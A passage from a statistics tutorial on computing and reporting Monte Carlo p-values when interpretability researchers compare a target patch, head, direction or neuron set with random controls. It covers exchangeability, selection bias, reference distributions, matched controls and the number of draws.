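In one example, the pool has 252 members and the researcher draws 100. When r = 4, the exact p-value is 0.0475 and the add-one p-value is 0.0495. When r = 0, the values are 0.0080 and 0.0099, so the add-one p-value is too large by nearly a quarter. For a square with 28,561 possible positions, the excess is at most about 0.00002, which is too small to need correcting. Even in a smaller pool, the excess may not affect the decision. *On the exactness of permutation tests* reports 10,000 simulated tests of a true null hypothesis, each with two groups of five observations and 20 shuffles. At a level of 0.05, the exact and add-one forms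 both had a rejection rate of 5.07%.

Pools inside a model can be much smaller. A transformer layer may have 12 attention heads, units that work in parallel and move information between positions in a text. If a researcher ablates one head and compares it with the other 11, then n = 11 and the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083, so no head in that layer can be significant at 0.05 by comparison with the others.

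Drawing more controls with replacement does not get round this limit. Suppose the researcher draws 99 times from the other 11 heads. The draws contain only 11 different comparisons, each repeated about nine times. If the target is the most influential of the 12 heads, then r = 0 and p = 1/100. But under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 1/12, or just over 8%. Hemerik and Goeman's conditions for random permutations rule this procedure out. They require draws with replacement to come from the whole set of permutations, including the one that leaves the data unchanged. Only draws without replacement may leave that one out.

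If the researcher does include the target in the pool, the exact formula is correct but can give odd results. For the most influential of 12 heads, each of 99 draws picks the target itself with probability 1/12. If the target is drawn eight times, pₑ is 0.047, and if it is drawn nine times, pₑ is 0.059. Whether the result is significant then depends on how many times the target happened to be drawn. The formula still keeps the error rate at or below 0.05 over many uses, but the repeated draws add no evidence about the head. With a pool this small, the researcher should test every member once and accept that the p-value cannot be lower than 1/12.

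### Draws that start from the target

A reference distribution can be hard to sample directly when the pool is too large to list, such as every connected region of a certain area or every table with given row and column totals. Researchers usually use a *Markov chain* instead, which starts from one member of the pool and makes many small random changes. They design the changes so that if the starting member is drawn from the reference distribution, the member at every later step also follows that distribution.

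If n results are each generated by starting at the target and taking a fixed number of steps, the n + 1 items (the target and the results) need not be exchangeable, because every result depends on the target. This is true even though each result by itself has the right distribution under the null hypothesis.

*Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can fail. The target is a number X from a standard normal distribution, and the statistic is X itself. One step of the chain multiplies the current number by −0.8 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If X is 1, its copies fall around −0.8, and almost none of them reach 1. With unlimited copies taken after one step, a test at 0.05 rejects whenever X is above about 0.55, which happens 29% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. After two steps, the copies tend to be on the same side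 of zero as X, and the same test rejects only about 0.02% of the time.

Besag and Clifford solved the problem in 1989. The researcher runs the chain backwards from the target for a fixed number of steps to a point called the hub, then runs n separate chains forwards from the hub for the same number of steps. The end points of these chains are the random perturbations. If the null hypothesis is true, the target is also distributed like the end of a forward chain from the hub. Given the hub, the target and the n end points are then independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable however short the chains are. They also proposed a version in which the researcher puts the target at a random position in a single long chain and extends the chain from it in both directions. Hanhijärvi and colleagues used the hub method for their random tables of zeros and ones, making each table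 by a series of small swaps that preserved the totals.

However, when the chains are short, the p-value depends heavily on which hub the researcher happened to reach. Increasing n doesn't help, because all the end points share that hub. Two researchers with the same target could get quite different p-values even with unlimited draws.

Barber and Ramdas prove a weaker guarantee for chains that start at the target and so avoid this variation. It requires an even number of steps and a reversible chain, meaning one that follows the same rule backwards as forwards. The midpoint of each walk then serves as a separate hub for the target and that one copy. The add-one p-value then falls at or below α with probability at most 2α, for any n and however slowly the chain moves. A researcher who wants an error rate of 5% can therefore test at 0.025. There is no such bound for an odd number of steps.

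### Shuffles of a single data set

Permutation tests need a condition that independent draws from a reference distribution don't. Hemerik and Goeman argue that Phipson and Smyth's proof is incomplete for permutations because it treats shuffled copies of one data set as independent samples, which they are not, since they all contain the same numbers. The proof needs the set of allowed shuffles to form a *group*, meaning that the set includes the shuffle that changes nothing and the reverse of each of its shuffles, and that doing any two of its shuffles in succession gives another member of the set.

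Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, show that the p-value can be invalid otherwise, using an example with four independent numbers from the same distribution. The statistic is the sum of the numbers in positions 1 and 2. Of the three shuffles in the set, one changes nothing, one swaps 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and one swaps 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both swaps replace the statistic with the sum of the other two numbers. Half the time the original sum is larger, so only the original arrangement reaches that value and the p-value is 1/3. A valid p-value would be 1/3 or less at most a third of the time.

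Doing the two swaps in turn gives a shuffle that exchanges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and this shuffle is not in the set. Adding it makes the set a group. The added shuffle leaves the statistic unchanged, so the smallest p-value becomes 2/4, which occurs half the time, as it should. Ramdas and colleagues also repair the test without enlarging the set, by picking one of the allowed shuffles at random and undoing it before applying each of the others. This gives a valid p-value, which in the example is 1/3 with probability 1/6, 2/3 with probability 1/3, and 1 with probability 1/2.

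Researchers have made this mistake in published work with *balanced permutations*, which move exactly half of each group in a trial into the other. These permutations don't form a mathematical group and can produce far too many false alarms, although they look like an improvement because they remove any trace of the original grouping from the shuffled data. Barber and Ramdas show that the error rate is at most roughly 2α, plus a term that they expect to shrink as the number of observations grows. An interpretability researcher who scrambles a prompt so that no word keeps its place is using a set of permutations with the same defect. Random squares and random directions don't need to form a group, because each one is a fresh draw from the reference distribution.

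### Choosing the target after looking

The discussion so far assumes that the researcher chose the target before measuring anything. People often try many patches, heads or directions and then test the one with the largest effect, which violates exchangeability more severely than ties or repeated draws do.

Suppose the researcher blanks out K candidate patches, keeps the one that lowers the probability of "dog" the most, and compares it with n new random patches. Suppose also that none of the candidates is special, so that all K + n patches are exchangeable, and that there are no ties. The patch with the largest effect overall is then equally likely to be any of them. The chosen candidate beats every random patch exactly when that largest effect belongs to one of the K candidates, which has probability

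K/(K + n).

For K = 50 and n = 99, this is 50/149, so a result reported as p = 0.01 would occur by chance about 34% of the time.

A level of 0.05 is even easier to reach. With 99 random patches, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis when r is at most 4, and fails to reject it only if the five largest effects among all the patches belong to random ones.

| Candidates tried (K) | Chance of p = 0.01 | Chance of p ≤ 0.05 |
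|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

Drawing more random patches doesn't help. As n grows, the chance that the best of 50 unremarkable candidates is significant at 0.05 rises towards 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. The extra draws give a more precise percentile for the chosen patch, which is near the top because the researcher picked the best of 50. That percentile is correct, but it doesn't support a theory about snouts, since anyone who tried 50 patches would probably have found something similar.

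Multiplying the p-value by K restores the guarantee, but this requires an accurate count of the candidates, and often none exists. In *Refit the Probe*, the target is a direction found by fitting a probe, which amounts to searching a continuous range of directions. The paper corrects for its eight primary ablation tests, and all the corrected p-values are at or below 0.02. That correction accounts for the number of tests, but it doesn't make a fitted direction exchangeable with 500 unfitted ones, so it is safer to treat the results as percentiles.

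**Fresh inputs.** One remedy is to choose the target on one set of inputs and test it on another. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of 50 attention heads on 20 sentences and picks the head with the largest effect. Part of its lead may be specific to those sentences and disappear on new ones. If the heads differed on the original sentences only through this kind of luck, the chosen head is no different from a random head on the new sentences, and its chance of having a larger effect than all 99 random heads falls from 0.34 to 0.01.

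But some heads may matter for almost everything the model does. If each head has the same effect on every sentence, the head with the largest effect on the old sentences will also have the largest effect on the new ones, and the chance stays at 0.34. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Passing the test on fresh inputs is therefore evidence that the head is influential in general, but not that it performs the task the researcher had in mind, because a head that damages every kind of output would also pass.

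**Repeating the search.** The other remedy is to select each control the same way as the target. For each of 99 controls, the researcher draws 50 random patches, applies the same selection rule and keeps the best one. The best of the 50 candidates is then compared with these 99 controls. If the candidates are no better than random patches, all 100 selected patches are exchangeable and the add-one p-value is valid again. The method also works when the search and the final measurement use different inputs, as long as every control goes through the same two steps. Luck with particular inputs then helps the controls as much as the target. General influence does too, because the random searches also pick out generally influential components.

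The null hypothesis is now that the researcher's 50 candidate patches are random squares. If they were generated that way, the null hypothesis is true by construction, and any rejection is a false alarm. The test is informative when the candidates come from another source, such as a method meant to find the important parts of an image. A small p-value then means that the method found a more damaging patch than a random search of the same size usually does.

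When the search covers the whole pool, every search through the same 12 heads returns the same head, so all the controls tie with the target and p = 1. The researcher has to randomize something else. Sarto Basso, Hochbaum and Vandin (2018), in *Efficient algorithms to discover alterations with complementary functional association in cancer*, had a similar problem with UNCOVER, a program that searches thousands of genetic alterations for the small set most strongly associated with a measurement on tumour samples, such as drug sensitivity. The exact version of the search finds the best set there is, so comparing that set with random sets would have been pointless. Instead, they shuffled the measurements among the samples, reran the entire search on each shuffled data set, and counted how often it found a set that scored at least as well as the original.

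Sarto Basso and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles. Two of their four main data sets gave the smallest attainable p-value, 1/1,001, and the third gave 0.026. The fourth concerned the activity of the protein β-catenin. The set of alterations the search selected there included some in APC and CTNNB1, two genes that biologists already associated with that protein. But the search did as well on 106 of the 1,000 shuffled data sets, which gave a p-value of 0.107, and the researchers accept that this set may be partly due to chance.

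Running n control searches takes n times as much computation as the original search. For the dog photograph, 99 control searches of 50 patches each bring the total to about 5,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 150 for the invalid test. UNCOVER took less than 10 seconds per search once it had prepared the data, so 1,000 repeats take under three hours. An older program for the same problem took 4,965 seconds for a single search on one of the data sets. At that speed, 1,000 repeats would take about eight weeks.

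## Choosing the random perturbations

The snout patch got a p-value of 0.03 when compared with 99 random squares that could land anywhere in the photograph. Suppose the dog fills a fifth of the picture, so about 20 of the squares cover part of it and the rest cover grass. Suppose also that the two squares that matched the snout's fall of 0.31 were both on the dog. Then about one in ten squares on the dog lowers the model's output as much as the snout patch does. If the researcher drew all 99 squares from positions on the dog, about ten would match, and p would be about 0.11.

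Squares that land on the background usually change the output less than the target does. If they always do, the tail probability for squares placed anywhere equals the tail probability for squares on the dog multiplied by the share of squares that land on the dog. For a dog in the distance, that share might be only 2%. Even the least influential patch on the dog could then have a tail probability of 0.02, and a test at the 0.05 level with 99 random squares would reject about 95% of the time.

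### Any disturbance, or this one in particular

Biologists who study genes have a similar problem. They switch off one gene in a cell, record how the activity of the other genes changes, and train models to predict the response. But disturbing a cell changes its activity whichever gene they choose. *Null importance* describes what can go wrong in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. Let A record whether a cell was perturbed, G which gene, and f(G) the model's prediction. A model can have

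I(A; f(G)) > 0 while I(G; f(G) | A = 1) = 0.

A model's predictions can depend on whether a cell was perturbed but not on which gene was perturbed. Comparing the model with the best constant prediction, which assigns the same response to every gene, would reveal this, because the model would do no better.

Random squares also provide the comparison for the snout patch, but the result depends on which squares are used. *Null importance* points out that evaluating models only on genes that already show a clear response changes the null hypothesis as well as the list of genes. Similarly, placing the random squares only on the dog, instead of anywhere in the photograph, changes the null hypothesis.

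### Why random directions are easy to beat

To choose a random direction in a model's activations, researchers usually draw d numbers from a normal distribution, one for each activation in a layer, and rescale the resulting vector to length one. This makes every direction equally likely, a property called *isotropy*.

How much such a direction overlaps with a target follows from symmetry. Rotate the axes so that the target lies along the first one. The cosine between the two directions is then the first entry of the random vector. The squares of its d entries sum to one, and no axis is favoured over another, so each square averages 1/d:

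E[cos²] = 1/d.

For d = 4,096 this is about 0.00024, and a typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. Measured values agree. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, where d = 2,560 and 1/√d is also about 0.02. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.0141 over 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, where d = 5,120 and 1/√d is 0.0140.

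The consequences are worst when the intervention removes a direction. Removing a random direction from a list of 4,096 activations takes away, on average, 0.024% of its squared length. Directions that researchers fit to data usually account for much more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, the fitted direction captured between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations, while the average for random directions was between 0.049% and 0.259%. Beating all 500 random directions on that measure shows that the representations vary a lot along the fitted direction, which might also be true of many other directions.

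The random control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has this weakness. The paper studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The researchers removed a set of directions, which they call the carrier, during fine-tuning. Removing a random set of the same size instead reduced misalignment by only 0.7%, with an interval from −7.0% to 7.6%. But k random directions out of 5,120 capture only about k/5,120 of the activations' squared length, and the carrier captures much more. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of removing these particular directions from that of removing any directions the model uses heavily. They also drew only one random set, so the add-one p-value could not have been below 1/2.

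Adding a direction, which researchers call *steering*, avoids part of this problem because the random direction can have the same length as the target. A random direction is still a weak comparison when the added vector is small, because the change in the test statistic is then proportional to the cosine between that vector and the direction in which the statistic rises fastest. With d = 4,096, a target whose cosine with that direction is 0.04 raises the statistic more than about 99.5% of random directions do, although a vector of the same length pointing in that direction would have 25 times the effect.

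A steering direction can easily pass a test against random directions and still not mean what its name suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects against five random directions of equal length. The standardized effect averaged 4.94 with the original answer labels and 0.00 with the labels reversed. With the original labels, the effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which random direction served as the control, so adding more random directions would not have revealed the problem that reversing the labels exposed.

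Large pushes are different, because a random direction can move the activations to values the model rarely produces. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tried to stop language models from revealing private data. They fine-tuned three models on invented medical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, is meant to stand for one concept. For each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data, they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the true data. As a control, they pushed the activations equally far in a random direction. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, the random pushes had more effect than suppressing the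 chosen feature for all four types of data, and about 11 times as much for email addresses.

### Directions that resemble the target

A stronger reference distribution draws directions using the activations' covariance, so that they point mostly where the activations vary most. One way is to take the difference between the activations for two random inputs and rescale it to the target's length. Suppose all the variation in a layer with 4,096 activations were spread equally over 50 dimensions. A direction drawn this way would capture 2% of the variance, which is close to what a fitted direction captures, while an isotropic one would capture 0.024% on average. A larger effect from the target than from these controls is therefore evidence that the effect isn't due only to how much variance the target captures.

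Luo and colleagues took a similar approach to testing a steering direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the truth. They built the direction by averaging the difference in activations between the two members of each of 128 pairs of examples. It raised their score by 4.23. They compared it with 320 isotropic directions and with 320 random directions within the activations' top eight principal components, the directions of greatest variation. None of the controls in either group reached 4.23, but the 95th percentile was much closer to it in the second group (3.84) than in the first (2.35).

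Luo and colleagues also matched the controls to the target by how much they disturb the model's output, because two directions of equal length can disturb it by very different amounts. They scaled every direction until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, measured by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses both kinds of matching, with 20 random directions of the target's length and 20 scaled, where possible, to within 10% of the target's KL divergence. Matching on length tests whether the target is unusually effective for its length. Researchers usually care more about whether its effect on the chosen behaviour is unusual for the general disturbance it causes, which matching on KL divergence tests.

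The controls can also be directions for other concepts. If the target is the difference between average activations for honest and dishonest statements, the controls might be the corresponding differences for hot and cold, old and new, and 97 more pairs. If the target is a sparse autoencoder feature, the controls can be other features from the same dictionary. When Lee and colleagues switched from isotropic directions to 20 such features, one of their results reversed. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the feature they had chosen to suppress names had more effect than the isotropic directions, but 14 of the 20 dictionary features had more effect than the chosen one, giving an add-one p-value of 15/21, or 0.71. In a middle layer of the same model, none of the 20 had nearly as much effect as the chosen feature.

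Researchers can also keep the target and change what they measure. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found a direction for morality by comparing a model's activations on 48 sentences about good actions with those on 48 about bad ones. Reversing the activations along this direction in Qwen2.5-7B reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. To check whether they had damaged the model more generally, they also had it rate animals by size, US states by temperature and weather by wetness. Those ratings did not change consistently.

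Cho and colleagues ablated the same directions throughout, so these control attributes are not a reference distribution. They show that the damage was selective, but not how many other directions would have lowered the moral ratings as much. Reversing the morality direction also raised the correlation between the model's ratings of economic value and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. This is harder to attribute to general damage, which should make ratings worse. However, the 0.55 comes from the best layer, so part of the gain may be due to selecting that layer.

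### Matched neurons

The simplest control for a set of neurons is a random set of the same size. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) located the 1% of units in each of seven language models that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on grammar tests by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. But the random units differ from the chosen ones in more than their response to grammar. For example, the chosen units may be in more important layers or be more active in general.

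The researcher can remove such differences by matching each target neuron to a control neuron. For each target, they list the other neurons in the same layer and module (the attention or feed-forward part of the layer) whose weights and average activity are within, say, 10% of the target's. Drawing one neuron from each list gives a control set that matches the target set on these properties.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, tried several controls for what they call keystone neurons, which stay highly active across prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and languages other than English. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 of them, or 0.0072% of its neurons, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 1,077. The table gives accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH500 (mathematics problems) after they set different groups of neurons to zero. For the controls within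 a single module type, it gives the lowest score over six types.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama, MMLU | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, anywhere | 70.6% | 48.6% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Random, within one module type | 70.2% | 45.0% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| Neurons with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 45.2% | 10.8% |

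Removing 1,077 neurons with large weights from Qwen cuts its mathematics score from 74.8% to 10.8%. A comparison with random neurons alone could suggest that removing that many neurons does little harm unless they are keystone neurons. Removing the keystone neurons still does more damage than any control. Ji and colleagues had to remove about 144,000 random neurons from Llama, 1,600 times the number of keystone neurons, before accuracy fell to zero on all four of their benchmarks.

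None of these controls matches the keystone neurons on activity, the property that Ji and colleagues used to find them. The results therefore don't show whether 90 other highly active neurons would also disable the model. Testing this might be hard, because the keystone neurons are among the most active in the network and few others may be active enough to match them.

### Altering the target and the controls in the same way

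Comparisons with matched controls can still mislead if the alteration changes one group more than the other. Zero ablation is the most likely to do this. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations, to a value the model may never have produced. A neuron that averages 0.2 with the same standard deviation moves only 0.2 standard deviations. Ji and colleagues report that keystone neurons have large average activations and vary little relative to those averages, so zeroing probably moves them much further outside their usual range than it moves ordinary neurons.

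Mean ablation reduces this difference, but the mean can also be unusual. If a neuron's activation is close to 0 on half the inputs and close to 10 on the rest, its mean is about 5, a value it never takes. *Resampled ablation*, which is activation patching with a randomly chosen donor input, uses only values that the model actually produces. The combination may still be new to the model, as when activations for a cat's snout are combined with those for a dog's fur. Resampled ablation also adds information from the donor input, so "dog" may become less probable because the copied activations suggest a cat, not because information about the dog is missing. Averaging over many donor inputs makes the result depend less on any one of them.

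Researchers can repeat the experiment with a different kind of ablation to check whether the result depends on it. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues used means instead of zeros, ablating the chosen units still did more damage than ablating random ones. Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of Llama's keystone neurons with averages, and in a separate test replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and module. Accuracy was zero in every case, so the collapse did not depend on setting activations to zero. They don't report the same replacements for random neurons, so there is no like-for-like comparison. But removing random neurons had so little effect that replacing them with averages would be unlikely to disable the model.

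The control that Lee and colleagues used is not fully matched to their intervention. The intervention subtracts twice the chosen feature's contribution, which roughly reverses a component the activations already had and leaves their length about the same. The control adds a component of the same size in a direction where the activations had almost none, which makes them longer. Most dictionary directions would have the same problem as controls, because only 32 features are active at a time. The added length may partly explain why the controls did so much damage in Gemma. Reversing the component along the control direction would not work well instead, since it would change almost nothing.

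In the dog example, a black snout patch calls for black random squares.

### What a small p-value means under each choice

| Reference distribution | What a small p-value rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Squares anywhere in the photograph | Any square of this size would do as much | Any part of the dog might do as much |
| Squares on the dog | Any part of the dog would do as much | What it is about the snout that matters |
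| Isotropic directions of equal length | Any push of this length would do as much | Any direction the model uses heavily might do as much |
| Directions with the activations' covariance | Any direction with a lot of variance would do as much | Directions for unrelated concepts might do as much |
| Directions for other concepts | Any direction that stands for a concept would do as much | Whether the direction stands for the concept in its name |
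| Directions fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting method gives such directions whatever the labels | Whether the labels coincide with something else, such as sentence length |
| Random neurons | Removing any set of this size would do as much | Location, weight size or activity might explain the effect |
| Neurons matched on layer, module, weight size and activity | Those four properties explain the effect | Some property outside the matching might explain it |

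### Too easy or too strict

Tests against random perturbations are arguably so easy to pass that they are hardly worth running. The calculation for random directions supports this, since even a small effect in a suitable direction can be larger than the effects of nearly all random directions. When the random perturbations are isotropic directions or squares on grass, a small p-value is only a minimum requirement.

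But researchers often fail to meet it. Lee and colleagues tested 36 interventions, and 17 looked successful by log-probability alone. They then also required that the private data fall in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and that both effects be at least five times those of random directions. Only one intervention passed, the one in the middle layer of Llama that also beat all 20 dictionary directions. It changed accuracy on three question-answering tests by at most one point. Its clear pass shows that the criterion could be met, which makes the other 35 failures informative.

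A negative result is weaker evidence when the test was unlikely to detect an effect. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues measured how much more probable the private data was after a text that contained it than after a text with a different value, and how much of this advantage remained when they set a feature to zero. They called a feature indistinguishable from a random direction if the amounts remaining in the two cases were within a factor of two of each other, which was true of 146 of 150 features. But by this criterion, a feature that removed nearly half of the advantage would still be indistinguishable from a random direction that removed none.

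Controls can also resemble the target so closely that they share the effect under test. Luo and colleagues had a third group of 320 controls, which they expected to be the strictest. They made each control by tossing a coin for each of their 128 pairs to decide whether to reverse the difference, and then averaging as before. Four of these controls beat the target, so p was 5/321, or about 0.016, and the target failed at their chosen level of 0.01. These four were largely copies of the target, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. A quarter of the group had cosines above 0.5, and within the group a direction's effect rose almost in step with its cosine.

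In the extreme case where all 128 differences pointed the same way, reversing some of them would change only the length and sign of the average. After rescaling, every control would be either the target or its exact opposite. About half would tie with the target, and p would be about 0.5 however well the direction worked. Using more pairs would not help. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference, not on the number of pairs.

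The p-value of 0.016 is still valid if reversing a pair makes no difference under the null hypothesis. But it shows less than it seems to, because the test can't separate the target from directions that contain most of it. Computing the cosines takes one line of algebra and no further runs of the model, and Luo and colleagues recommend publishing them with the p-value. The same check is useful for *How Far Can You Steer?*, which also shuffles labels within pairs and reports that the shuffled directions had effects near zero. Reversed copies cancel upright ones in an average, so the average can be near zero even if the individual directions had strong effects.

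Using directions for other concepts as controls carries the same risk. Cho and colleagues projected their test sentences onto the directions for morality and grammaticality. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of projections had a correlation of 0.75, although the sentences varied independently in morality and grammaticality. A researcher who used the grammaticality direction as a control for morality would be comparing the morality direction partly with itself.

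In the photograph, random squares can overlap the target. If the researcher moves the 56-pixel snout patch ten pixels to one side, it still covers 82% of the same area. If the random squares were limited to the dog's head, many would hide most of the snout, and p would be large even if the classifier relied on the snout alone. Forbidding squares that overlap the target would avoid this but break exchangeability. Suppose 8% of positions hide enough of the snout to matter, and any two of these positions overlap. A target placed at random would land on one of them 8% of the time. None of its controls could, so p would equal 0.01 eight times as often as it should.

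A researcher can test the target against several reference distributions, from loose to strict, rather than rely on one, and report how much each set of controls overlaps with the target. If the claim is that the target beats all of them, the researcher compares the largest p-value with α, without correcting for the number of tests. If the target beats the loose controls but not the strict ones, the overlap helps to show whether the claim was too specific or the controls were too similar to the target. In the snout example, the researcher would check whether the squares that matched the snout were on the dog's paws or on its nose.

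## How many random perturbations to draw

A researcher who compares the snout patch with 99 random squares can't report a p-value below 0.01, however much the snout affects the model's output. Drawing more squares lowers that limit and makes the result more repeatable, but each square requires another run of the model. The right number of squares depends on the significance level, how close the target's p-value is to that level, and how many other targets the researcher is testing.

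### The smallest attainable p-value

If no random perturbation matches the target, r = 0 and the add-one p-value is at its minimum, 1/(n+1). The table gives this minimum for several values of n, including 320, the number of random directions that Luo and colleagues drew for each group of controls. It also gives the values of r that are significant at two common levels.

| n | Smallest attainable p-value | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.01 |
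|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | r = 0 | never |
| 99 | 0.01 | r ≤ 4 | r = 0 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | r ≤ 15 | r ≤ 2 |
| 999 | 0.001 | r ≤ 49 | r ≤ 9 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | r ≤ 499 | r ≤ 99 |

Each further decimal place in the p-value takes ten times as many draws, as Abrams and colleagues point out. Interpretability studies often use small control groups. With five random directions, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, if one random direction matches the tested direction's effect.

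Researchers usually choose n so that α(n+1) is a whole number, which makes the type I error rate exactly α. For α = 0.05 this gives 19, 39, 59 and so on, and for α = 0.01 it gives 99, 199, 299 and so on. Any other n makes the test stricter than intended, sometimes much stricter when n is small. With 38 draws at α = 0.05, α(n+1) is 1.95, so only r = 0 is significant and the error rate is 1/39, about half the intended rate. A target with a tail probability of 0.02 has a 68% chance of being significant with 19 draws but only 46% with 38, because twice as many draws have to fall short of it. With 39 draws, the result is still significant if one draw equals or exceeds the target, so the chance rises to 82%.

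Racine and MacKinnon (2004), in *Simulation-based Tests that can Use Any Number of Simulations*, remove the restriction on n by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to r instead of adding one. This is Hemerik and Goeman's tie-breaking formula for the case without ties, so the error rate is exactly α for any n. But it can't make up for a very small n. With nine draws and α = 0.01, even a target that beats every possible control is significant only 10% of the time, when the random number is below 0.1. The formula is useful if each draw means retraining a model, but for random squares it is easier to draw the 39th square.

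### Power

With 19 draws, the test has less power than with 9,999 but the same false alarm rate, provided α(n+1) is a whole number. For a target that 3% of random squares match, the chance of rejection at the 0.05 level is 56% with 19 draws, 82% with 99, and about 98% with 399.

Davidson and MacKinnon, in *Bootstrap Tests*, measured how much power is lost by limiting the number of draws, using simulations of a million tests in which both the target and the draws varied. In their worst case, at the 0.01 level, a test detected the effect 62% of the time with unlimited draws and 50% of the time with 99. The loss was roughly proportional to 1/(n+1), so doubling the number of draws about halved it. They concluded that keeping the loss below one percentage point takes about 399 draws at the 0.05 level and 1,499 at the 0.01 level. These numbers come only from a simple t-test on four observations.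 A theoretical bound that they also discuss allows much larger losses in other cases.

### Monte Carlo error

Two researchers who test the same patch with different random squares will get slightly different p-values. The usual measure of this variation is the *Monte Carlo standard error*,

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the tail probability. For p = 0.05, MacKinnon (2007), in *Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, gives standard errors of 0.0219 for 99 draws, 0.0069 for 999 and 0.0022 for 9,999. With 99 draws the error is almost half the size of the quantity itself. He considers it risky to use fewer than 999 draws unless computation is expensive.

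The formula can be turned round to find how many draws give a chosen standard error ε. Precision matters most when the tail probability is close to α, which leads to the rule

n ≥ α(1 − α)/ε².

*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* uses α = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, for which the rule gives 0.0475/0.000025 = 1,900 draws. The paper's more exact version subtracts one, and 1,899 also makes α(n+1) a whole number. For the same relative precision at α = 0.01, ε is 0.001 and n is 9,900. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Lowering the smallest attainable p-value therefore takes far fewer draws than estimating a particular p-value precisely.

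A target far from the threshold needs less precision. If 40 of the first 99 random squares match it, you can decide that it isn't significant without drawing another 1,800. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) uses the term *resampling risk* for the probability that a test with a limited number of draws gives a different decision from one with unlimited draws. For a target with a tail probability of 0.03, tested at 0.05, this risk is 44% with 19 draws, 18% with 99 and about 2% with 399.

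### Reporting an interval

The simplest way to show Monte Carlo error is to report a binomial confidence interval for the tail probability beside the p-value, as Broman and Caffo advise. The standard error isn't suitable when r is small. If r = 0, putting r/n into the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that no square could ever match the target.

An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. Its upper limit is the tail probability at which a count of r or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the one at which a count of r or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Most statistical software computes both. For the snout patch, the researcher could write:

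> Two of 99 random squares lowered the probability of "dog" by at least as much as the snout patch (2.0%, 95% interval 0.2% to 7.1%; add-one p = 0.03).

With 20 matches in 999 draws, the p-value would be 0.021 and the interval 1.2% to 3.1%. The estimate is almost the same, but the whole interval is now below 5%, so repeating the test with new squares would very likely lead to the same decision.

When r = 0, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 3.7% for 99 draws. A target that beats all 99 random squares has a p-value of 0.01, but as many as about 1 in 27 squares might still match it.

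### Testing several targets

Researchers who test many heads, directions or patches need smaller p-values, and so more draws. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, m, is Bonferroni's correction, and it amounts to comparing each p-value with α/m. It controls the *familywise error rate*, the probability of rejecting even one true null hypothesis. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses:

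1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one above its threshold. Reject all the hypotheses before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections, with the proportion counted as zero when nothing is rejected. The researcher again sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires the p-values to be independent or to have a particular form of positive dependence, whereas Holm's correction works under any dependence.

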